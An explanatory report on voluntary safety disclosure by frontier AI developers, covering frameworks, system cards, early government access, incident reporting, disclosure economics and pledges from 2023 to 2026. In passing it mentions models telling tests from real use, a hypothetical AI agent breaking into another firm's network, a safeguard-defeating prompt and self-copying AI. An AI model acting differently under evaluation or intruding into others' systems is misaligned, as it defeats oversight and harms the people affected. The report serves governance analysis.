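# Voluntary disclosure of safety plans by frontier AI developers

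## What do AI developers disclose voluntarily, and to whom?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell outsiders a good deal about the dangers of those systems, often without being legally required to. They publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, let government scientists test models before public release, and warn one another about attacks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts in more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of the practices into law.

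*Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The label depends on how a company's models compare with its rivals', so a model that put its developer at the frontier in 2023 would not do so today.

Outsiders want disclosure because much testing happens in private. When the UK government founded its testing institute, it observed in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. Developers also lacked clear channels for passing information to government.

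### The main kinds of disclosure

A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what capability level prompts it to act, and what it then does. Its promises often have an if-then form. A company might write that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain safeguards are ready. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI. All nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication of the framework, which the developer may redact. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. "Safety plan" is a looser term for any statement of what a developer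 will do about risk, whether in a general framework or for a single model.

A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. It contains results for an existing model, whereas a framework applies to models that may not exist yet. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar document, the transparency report, which explains how a company evaluates severe risks, applies safeguards and decides on deployment. The results deserve some caution because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release can miss a dangerous capability.

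*Early access* means letting an outside body test a model before its release. The outside body can then run its own experiments instead of relying on the developer's summary. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers frequently give US government evaluators models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. They do this because evaluators can learn little about how much information on pathogens a model could provide if it refuses to discuss them.

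An *incident report* is a developer's notice that its model caused, or nearly caused, harm or unauthorised access. What counts as an incident is less settled than the scope of the other disclosures. OpenAI proposes that companies report dangerous model behaviour and the theft of sensitive model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model works), but its proposal refers to incidents involving deployed models. Read literally, that would exclude a model breaking into someone's computers during a test. CSIS found that deadlines also vary, with a 72-hour limit in New York's law and limits that depend on severity in California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

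### What, when and to whom

Voluntary disclosures vary in subject, audience and timing. A developer may disclose a general safety plan, facts about one model, or an incident. It may share this information with the public, a government body or rival developers, and may do so before training, before release or after release.

Recipients can do more with a disclosure the earlier they receive it. Someone who reads a framework before training begins can object that a threshold is too high while the company can still easily change it. A tester who finds a flaw before release gives the developer a chance to fix it first. Disclosure after release is less useful, though it can still help outsiders limit damage and learn for next time.

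How frank a company can be depends on its audience. Detailed instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards would help other developers defend their own models, but would also help attackers if published on a public website. The UK government noted that competition law and worries about intellectual property can restrict what rival firms tell each other, and proposed its institute as a trusted intermediary.

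What developers disclose tends to vary with the audience and the timing. They mostly publish general plans early, but give access to unreleased models privately and late in development. An incident can concern everybody, though each audience may get a different amount of detail. A developer can therefore be open with a government without informing the public. NIST reported that US government testers had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that remained unreleased. The public learns of the findings only if the developer or the government publishes them.

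### The bodies that receive disclosures

Five coordinating bodies, meaning organisations that receive disclosures from several developers, matter most. Only the EU AI Office has legal power to compel them.

**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main contact point for AI companies and tests their models for national security risks. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies give it early access and technical information, and according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* they take part "on a voluntary basis". According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had an allocation of $10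 million a year. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

**UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and says it has access to leading models before deployment, but it cannot demand that access. According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions.

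**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It receives safety documentation and reports of serious incidents. Signing the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements, is voluntary, but developers must meet those requirements whether or not they sign. The Office can demand information, and the Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

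The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the main organised channel through which large AI developers share safety practices and risk information with competitors. Because it is a private association, it has no public authority over its members and no authority of any kind over companies that don't join.

The **Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)** hosts a reporting framework that grew out of the G7, a group of large democracies. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD does not test models and cannot force a company to reply.

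### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

Companies and governments use the same word for arrangements that differ a great deal in what happens to a company that says no.

Developers sometimes disclose nothing, because disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly described how they work with UK AISI on their models' safeguards. The institute calls this work "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Another developer could do the same work without disclosing it.

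Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made their pledges publicly, so they lose credibility if they break them, but they did not agree to any penalty. CSIS places the commitments among the lightest schemes in its comparison and suggests that governments probably negotiated the wording with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

A signed agreement specifies whom a company will deal with and on what terms. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the US institute announced the first such testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement of the later agreements mentions no penalty for a developer that withdraws, though withdrawing from a signed agreement is more visible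 than never offering access.

Some voluntary requests are hard to refuse. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order expressly rules out using the relevant section to create a mandatory licence or preclearance, so a developer can formally decline. But only weeks earlier, the administration had been considering a stricter process. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who wanted models with security implications released only "after they've been proven safe". On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

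CSIS does not connect that directive to any refusal to disclose, and it would be wrong to treat it as punishment for one. The directive does show that the government making the request can also cut a developer off from customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the mechanisms behind it, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. That reading seems right, since the order creates no duty but a sensible company would think hard before ignoring it.

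### One imagined release

Suppose a US company plans to give a new model to a few trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public some weeks later. Its safety framework is on its website before training starts. The company expects the model to be good at finding flaws in software, so it adds a threshold for cyber capabilities to the framework, and anyone can read the revision. It has also answered the OECD's questions, which concern its practices as a whole rather than this model.

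Partway through development, the company's tests confirm the expectation. It asks the US government whether the model is a *covered frontier model*, the order's term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold of a classified government benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides. Meanwhile, the company's engineers discover a prompt that defeats the safeguards on one of their older models and may well work on other companies' models. They send the details to fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the public hears about neither this exchange nor the one with the government.

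The government's answer is yes. The order lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, rather than its public release, so access can begin on 30 January. The company gives CAISI a version with reduced safeguards, under terms that protect its trade secrets, and makes a separate arrangement with UK AISI. It also works with the US government to choose the partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. The testers report several weaknesses, and the company fixes most of them and disputes one. Neither body can stop the release, even if it thinks the company is wrong.

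The public gets a system card on the day of the general release. Unless a law or agreement settles the matter, the company decides whether the card mentions the disputed weakness. CAISI's agreements also allow it to keep testing the model after deployment.

Six weeks later, a customer's AI agent running on the model breaks into another firm's network. The developer sends an incident report to CAISI, warns the other Forum members and, once it has fixed the vulnerability, publishes an account of the incident. Not all of the developer's disclosures are voluntary, though. If the company is large enough to fall under the state laws, California requires it to publish its framework and New York requires it to report the incident within 72 hours. If it sells the model in Europe, it may also have to report the incident to the EU AI Office.

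### Turning points, July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Leading US developers make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- **November 2023:** The UK founds its AI Safety Institute; Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have promised it pre-release access, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts.
- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul; CSIS counts 20 signatories.
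- **September 2025:** California's governor signs S.B. 53, which turns publication of a safety framework into a legal duty for large developers.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early access to covered frontier models.
- **29 September 2026:** Six US companies sign the Accord at the White House and agree to work with independent auditors, a term reported in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

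## Why disclose what no law requires?

Around 1980, economists began to build formal models of why a seller would volunteer information that might hurt its sales. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, almost every seller tells buyers the truth without a law requiring it, even if its product is poor. AI developers meet only some of those conditions, which helps explain why they publish some things and withhold others.

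### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many apples each box holds. The seller may label a box vaguely or leave it blank, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the fewest apples consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the exact number.

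The proof compares any two levels of quality. If a seller made the same vague statement whether its product was good or bad, buyers would pay a price somewhere between the two. But a seller with a good product could get more by proving exactly how good it is, so it would drop the vague statement, and buyers could work out that any seller still making it had a bad product. Buyers can reason this way without past experience of the seller, as long as they know that it has the information and could prove it at no cost.

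Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* using what he called a persuasion game, in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses which facts to show the decision-maker. His examples include a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator, which is closer to an AI developer's position than selling fruit. The decision-maker treats any missing fact as unfavourable, so the interested party does best to disclose everything relevant.

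*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, explains a process economists call *unravelling*. The best firm discloses first to set itself apart, the second-best firm then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent. If unravelling were complete, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. Grossman drew that conclusion for disclosures that are free and easy to check, but warned readers to view it with "extreme caution" because his result fails when disclosure is costly.

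### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which, so they value each silent developer at the average score of those still silent. A developer discloses if its score, minus what it would lose by disclosing, is higher than that average.

When disclosure is free, the process runs as follows.

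| Round | Still silent | Average of the silent | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

In the first round, the developer at 60 gains nothing by disclosing, because outsiders already value it at 60. Once the two best developers have disclosed, outsiders value those still silent at 40, so the developer at 60 now gains by disclosing too. The developer at 20 never discloses, but outsiders can eventually infer its value from its silence.

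Now suppose disclosure costs each developer 25.

| Round | Still silent | Average of the silent | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100, which keeps 75; 80 would keep only 55 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80, which keeps 55 |
| 3 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | Nobody; 60 would keep only 35 |

Outsiders value each of the three silent developers at 40, which is 20 points too low for the developer at 60 and 20 points too high for the one at 20. The developer at 60 stays silent because disclosure costs too much, and the worst developer benefits. If disclosure cost 15, the developer at 60 would disclose too. At a cost of 35, only the best developer would disclose, and at 40 or more, none would.

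The outcome also depends on what outsiders expect at the start. If they already expect the developer at 60 to disclose, they value a silent developer at 30, the average of 20 and 40. The developer at 60 gets 35 by disclosing and only 30 by staying silent, so it discloses, as outsiders expected. Three developers now disclose instead of two, although the cost of disclosing is still 25. Customers or governments can therefore sometimes get more disclosure by coming to expect it.

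### Why unravelling stops

Real firms disclose less than the simple theory predicts. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, which in 2011 began letting restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Restaurants posted grades for only 58 per cent of later inspections. Those with worse results generally posted less often, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants may have stayed silent to signal confidence. If some AI developers do the same, counting the pages they publish would be a poor way to rank them.

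The simplest explanation for a developer's silence is the cost of disclosure. Robert Verrecchia modelled this in 1983, and Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the finding that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before the firm reveals it. In later work, Verrecchia found that more precise information makes firms more willing to disclose, because withholding it harms them more. Safety tests are not very precise, partly because models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so outsiders have less reason to think worse of a developer that withholds a result.

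Safety frameworks don't fit Verrecchia's cost model well. In that model, every firm pays the same fee to disclose, and the firms with the best news find it worth paying. Writing a safety framework costs little for a company that spends billions on computing. The main cost comes later, if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and the developer has to delay its release while it builds safeguards. A developer that would quietly drop its promise need not expect that cost, so the least sincere developer may face the lowest cost. Publication alone is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

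### Doubt about what a developer knows

A firm can also stay silent safely when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later economists took from his paper the explanation that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Four years earlier, Milgrom had built a model in which the audience can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing that assumption but did not pursue the idea.

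*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller that tests its product, sometimes with inconclusive results. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether its silence means the result was bad or inconclusive.

Suppose disclosure is free again, and the five developers are joined by five more that have run no tests. Nobody knows the new developers' scores, so outsiders value each at 60, the industry average. If all ten are silent, the average is 60, so the developers at 80 and 100 disclose. The average of the remaining eight falls to 52.5, so the developer at 60 discloses too. The remaining seven average about 51, and disclosure stops there because the developer at 40 would lose by disclosing. The developers at 20 and 40 both know they have a problem and could prove it at no cost, but if they stay silent, outsiders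 can't distinguish them from developers that never ran tests.

Readers' uncertainty about whether a developer has anything to disclose explains little about whether it publishes a framework, since anyone can check the company's website and a company without a framework could write one. This uncertainty explains much more about what system cards omit. If a card contains no result on whether the model can help with biological weapons, the developer may not have run the test, may have found the result unclear, or may have disliked the result. A developer could remove much of the doubt by announcing its list of tests before running them, since readers would then notice a missing result.

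The distinction between cost and doubt matters for anyone trying to get more disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models both. In each case managers reveal only sufficiently good news, but making shares easier to trade increases disclosure when cost is the obstacle and can reduce it when investors doubt that the manager knows anything. The paper models a stock market, so the details do not carry over to AI, but the right remedy probably still depends on why a developer stays silent. Making system cards cheaper to produce, for example, would do little to bring out a result that outsiders do not know exists.

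### Promises nobody can check yet

The most serious difficulty for safety frameworks is that they are mostly promises. Unravelling requires claims that someone can verify, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model is even harder to check, because on the day of publication there is no fact to compare it with. If a developer at 20 can publish the same promise as one at 100, and all five publish it, outsiders will again value each of them at 60.

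In Grossman's account, sellers can use warranties to show qualities that buyers cannot check. A car buyer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built the car, but can easily see whether it breaks down. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs the manufacturer more if the car is bad. Buyers who see only a partial warranty infer that the seller expects trouble, so even a monopolist ends up offering a full one.

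An if-then promise in a safety framework is something like a warranty, since it commits the company to a particular response if a specified event occurs, but it lacks the features that make a warranty informative. The developer usually runs and interprets the tests, so it decides for itself whether the event has occurred. It can often change the threshold beforehand. If it breaks the promise, it owes nobody any money unless a law or contract requires payment. The main penalty is damage to its reputation, which depends on somebody noticing the breach. A framework would come closer to Grossman's warranty if an outside body decided when a model had crossed a threshold and the developer faced a definite penalty for releasing it anyway.

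The signatories of the Accord have agreed to work with independent auditors, which could help with verification. Dranove and Jin urge some caution, citing Enron, whose collapse raised doubts about accounting firms that sold consulting services to the clients they audited. The US securities regulator then barred accounting firms from doing both for the same client. An AI auditor that hoped for other business from a developer would face a similar temptation to be lenient.

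Even checkable facts can mislead when there are too many to absorb. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and discounts them accordingly, but never sees the rest. A system card can contain many accurate test results, but most readers will remember only the few in its summary.

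### What a developer stands to gain

Companies also have strategic reasons to disclose, beyond earning a better opinion among outsiders. One is to head off regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the observation that organising and lobbying for a law is expensive. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide measures worth just over 70, the law would add less than 30, so the campaign is no longer worth running. The companies avoid the stricter law, the public gets most of the benefit, and nobody pays for a political fight. They found that US firms cut toxic releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat.

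If public anger after a disaster reduces the cost of a campaign from 30 to 10, voluntary measures must be worth more than 90 to prevent it. Dranove and Jin note that several American disclosure laws followed scandals, including exposés of the meat-packing industry before the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Companies that rely on voluntary measures to avoid regulation are therefore vulnerable to their rivals' accidents as well as their own.

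Evidence of this motive among AI developers is circumstantial. Officials were often considering a stricter alternative when companies accepted voluntary terms, as they were before the executive order of June 2026, but it is unclear how much the companies' cooperation influenced the officials' choice. Developers did not prevent all legislation, since California made publishing a safety framework compulsory in 2025. They may have had more success in shaping it, because the requirements common to the schemes that CSIS compared resemble what some developers were already doing. Companies may have steered lawmakers towards duties they could easily meet, or lawmakers may have copied a practice they thought sensible.

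Customers' trust seems a weaker motive for disclosure than companies' marketing might suggest. Disclosure can help a seller without an established name, and Dranove and Jin repeat the common view that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers enter the American market in the 1970s. But those reviews helped buyers choose a car for themselves, while safety frameworks deal largely with harm to strangers, such as the victims of a biological attack. A business choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to protect them. Unravelling depends on an audience that rewards quality, and for safety frameworks that audience is more likely to be governments, some investors, and the company's own staff.

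Access to government expertise is a more convincing motive. Agencies that work on weapons and cyber attacks hold classified knowledge that a company cannot get by hiring more scientists. Developers have given US government testers models with weakened safeguards, and the public may never see the results. A company trying only to impress customers would have little reason to do this, beyond the credit it gets for announcing the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said that working with UK AISI helped them with their safeguards. Still, a developer may value officials' goodwill as much as their advice, particularly when the same government controls its exports, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

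Finally, a developer may disclose to constrain its rivals. One company's announcement can make the silence of others conspicuous. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, describe other banks making similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries. An AI developer might hope that publishing a framework will prompt its competitors to publish theirs, or might offer to restrain itself if they do too. It can also ask for a law. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide incident reporting, which would apply to its competitors and would probably be easier for large developers than for small ones. The proposal is consistent with a wish to constrain rivals, but a company that sincerely wanted better reporting would make it too.

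### Reasons to stay silent

A developer must weigh these gains against the value of the information it gives away. Economists call information *proprietary* if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and much of what outsiders want to know about AI models is proprietary in this sense. Competitors can learn how capable an unreleased model is from its test results, and they may learn how the developer trained it from a detailed account of its safeguards. The evidence for this concern is fairly good, since the UK government cited intellectual property as an obstacle to sharing and every scheme in the CSIS comparison lets developers redact the frameworks they publish. Confidential disclosure to a government institute avoids part of the problem, which may be one reason developers give governments more detail than they give the public.

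Security is another reason for redaction, and sometimes a better one, since attackers also read published documents. But readers outside the company can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or saves the company from embarrassment.

Legal liability can lead firms to disclose too little or too much. A future plaintiff can quote any specific promise a developer publishes, so the developer's lawyers have reason to prefer softer wording. Grossman described how firms that must disclose every material fact react in the opposite way. Afraid that a buyer will later sue over an omission, they disclose so much information, much of it irrelevant, that readers can no longer tell good firms from bad ones. Little direct evidence shows how much either fear influences AI developers, who seldom explain in public why they left something out.

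Disclosure also invites scrutiny, because critics can compare a published threshold with what the developer later did and accuse it of breaking its word. They cannot make that accusation against a company that promised nothing, although outside raters can give it a low score for its silence. Dranove and Jin mention a related worry, that a firm with good results today may hesitate to publish them because people will then expect it to publish the next set, which may be worse. This seems a real danger for AI developers, whose models gain new and possibly dangerous capabilities with each release.

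A developer can avoid several of these drawbacks by not looking for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. Similarly, an AI developer could skip an expensive test whose result might delay a release, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did not know which tests to expect.

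Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes are less harmful than others, because disclosure could reduce demand for the whole industry's product. Several AI developers, by contrast, talk openly about the catastrophes their technology might cause. One likely reason is that dangerous capabilities are often valuable. A model that can find flaws in software is a security risk, but it is also a product that companies will pay for, so a developer that reports the danger also advertises the model. The usual theory of disclosure ranks products on a single scale of quality, so it doesn't account for facts that are both good and bad news. This overlap between danger and value also suggests treating a system card's sections on capabilities and safeguards differently, because a developer has a commercial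 reason to report that its model is powerful but much less reason to report that its safeguards failed.

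## What have developers promised to disclose?

Frontier AI developers have made most of their public disclosure promises in groups, usually around a government event. The earliest set, from July 2023, contains the firmest promise to report on individual models. Later pledges mostly concern a company's general policies and let the company decide how much to reveal.

### The 2023 pledges

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

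The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. That wording sets no amount and no date, so a company could satisfy it by sharing very little. The only concrete element was each company's promise to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum.

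The commitment on public reporting was much more precise. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. Each report would cover the safety tests they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on issues such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Today's system cards are close to the reports described here.

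The promise still had gaps. It applied only to public releases, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without reporting on it. It set no deadline for the report, which could therefore appear weeks after the model. It also covered only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that phrase means the frontier of July 2023, the promise covers nearly every major model released since. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company whose new model is slightly behind its rivals' doesn't have to publish a report. The examples favour the first reading, but the companies never agreed on a body that could settle the question.

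Later in 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. The government published its own guide to good practice at the same time. In a section on reporting and information sharing, it suggested that companies match the level of detail to the audience and tell governments more than they tell the public.

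The companies' answers mostly described what they already did or hoped to do. Readers could compare them, but would have struggled to show later that a company had broken a promise. The Bletchley summit had more effect on governments than on companies. Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt (2026), who reviewed the AI summits for the Carnegie Endowment, credit Bletchley with producing safety institutes and a scientific reporting mechanism, and Seoul with the voluntary corporate commitments.

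### Seoul's two tiers

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The group was more international than the one at the White House and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. More companies joined later, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

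The signatories agreed to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also accepted that they might have to abandon a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company promised to tell the public how it is carrying out its commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information". It should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", such as its home government or a body that government has appointed.

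Suppose a US company finds that its new model can help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on suspicious orders. It could tell the public that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological risk and that it had added safeguards. Publishing the prompts that worked would help attackers, so the company would give them to CAISI instead.

The arrangement is sensible, but the company controls each step. It decides whether publication would increase risk and which outsiders to trust, and it shares confidential detail with them only "as appropriate". It may withhold commercial secrets only if the harm from revealing them would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, but nobody outside the company makes that judgment. The wording leaves unclear whether the same test applies to safety risks.

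The commitments mention sharing information with home governments, which are in Paris for Mistral, Beijing for Zhipu and Washington for OpenAI. A company could share everything it should and still leave most of the affected countries uninformed, unless governments pass the information on. The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in their risk assessments, if they do at all, so a company that involves no outsiders could meet that commitment by saying so.

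### A common questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, through their Hiroshima AI Process. In wording close to that of the White House commitments, they ask developers to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They also ask developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academics. The Seoul signatories made no specific promise about incidents.

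The code had no way to show whether anyone followed it until the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. At the launch, thirteen companies said they would complete the first round, with answers due by 15 April. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, such as NTT and Fujitsu. Meta and xAI were not among them.

Readers can compare two companies' answers to the questionnaire more easily than they can compare two safety frameworks. But because the questions concern general practices, a developer can truthfully write that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release without saying what any test found.

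### China, New Delhi and Dumfries House

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed similar safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be open about their safety practices. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to publish thresholds for severe risks by a fixed date, although Zhipu also signed the Seoul pledge, which includes that promise. Officials in Beijing probably learn more than the companies promised to disclose, since Chinese law already requires companies to submit security assessments for many public AI services.

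The subject changed at the February 2026 summit in India. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments consist of two voluntary pledges. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. One pledge involves disclosure. According to the Daily Excelsior, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described it as sharing "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. The other concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

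Fortune (2026) called these pledges "a pair of safety commitments", which seems generous, because neither pledge, as the minister described it, would reveal that a model had acquired a dangerous capability. Usage figures could help a labour ministry plan for lost jobs, and multilingual tests might show that a safeguard works in English but fails in Hindi.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, return to the subject of danger but may not call for disclosure. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

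Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings. The closest to a disclosure clause is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". That could mean a chatbot should tell users it is a machine, or that engineers should be able to work out why it gave an answer. A developer could meet either requirement without telling any government what its tests had found. Another heading rules out unaccountable power, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line from the principles that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Being responsible for a harm does not necessarily require a developer to warn people about it beforehand.

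The passage closest to the concerns of a safety framework deals with biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves and attacks on critical systems. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, absolute limits in these areas will need an international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards must answer for it. The account does not identify who would hold them accountable. Each principle also comes with practical implications, which could include a request for disclosure, but neither Ditchley's announcement nor the press coverage mentions one.

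It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Ditchley refers only to people who contributed. Ditchley also says it did not intend to "prescribe a regulatory system". The Accord that six US companies signed in September is more demanding in this respect, with its first deadlines on 31 December, according to LaCasse.

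None of these seven pledges gives an independent body the job of checking whether companies keep it.

| Pledge | Who made it | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 US companies, later 16 | None for each report | The public; governments and other companies for some risks |
| Bletchley policies, 2023 | Leading developers, at the UK's request | Before the November summit | The public |
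| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Framework due by February 2025 | The public; trusted bodies for sensitive detail |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | None | Mainly the public |
| Hiroshima reporting, February 2025 | 13 companies at launch | First answers due by 15 April 2025 | The OECD, which publishes them |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 5 US companies and several Indian ones | None reported | Policymakers, though reports name no particular body |
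| Dumfries House, December 2026 | Participants from at least 6 companies | None reported | Nobody named |

### Inside a safety framework

The Seoul pledge produced the longest documents, because each company had to turn a page of general commitments into its own policy. Most of these frameworks include a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard, a decision rule and a clause on what the company will disclose to outsiders. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is an example.

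OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" threshold concerns help in creating new and highly dangerous threats.

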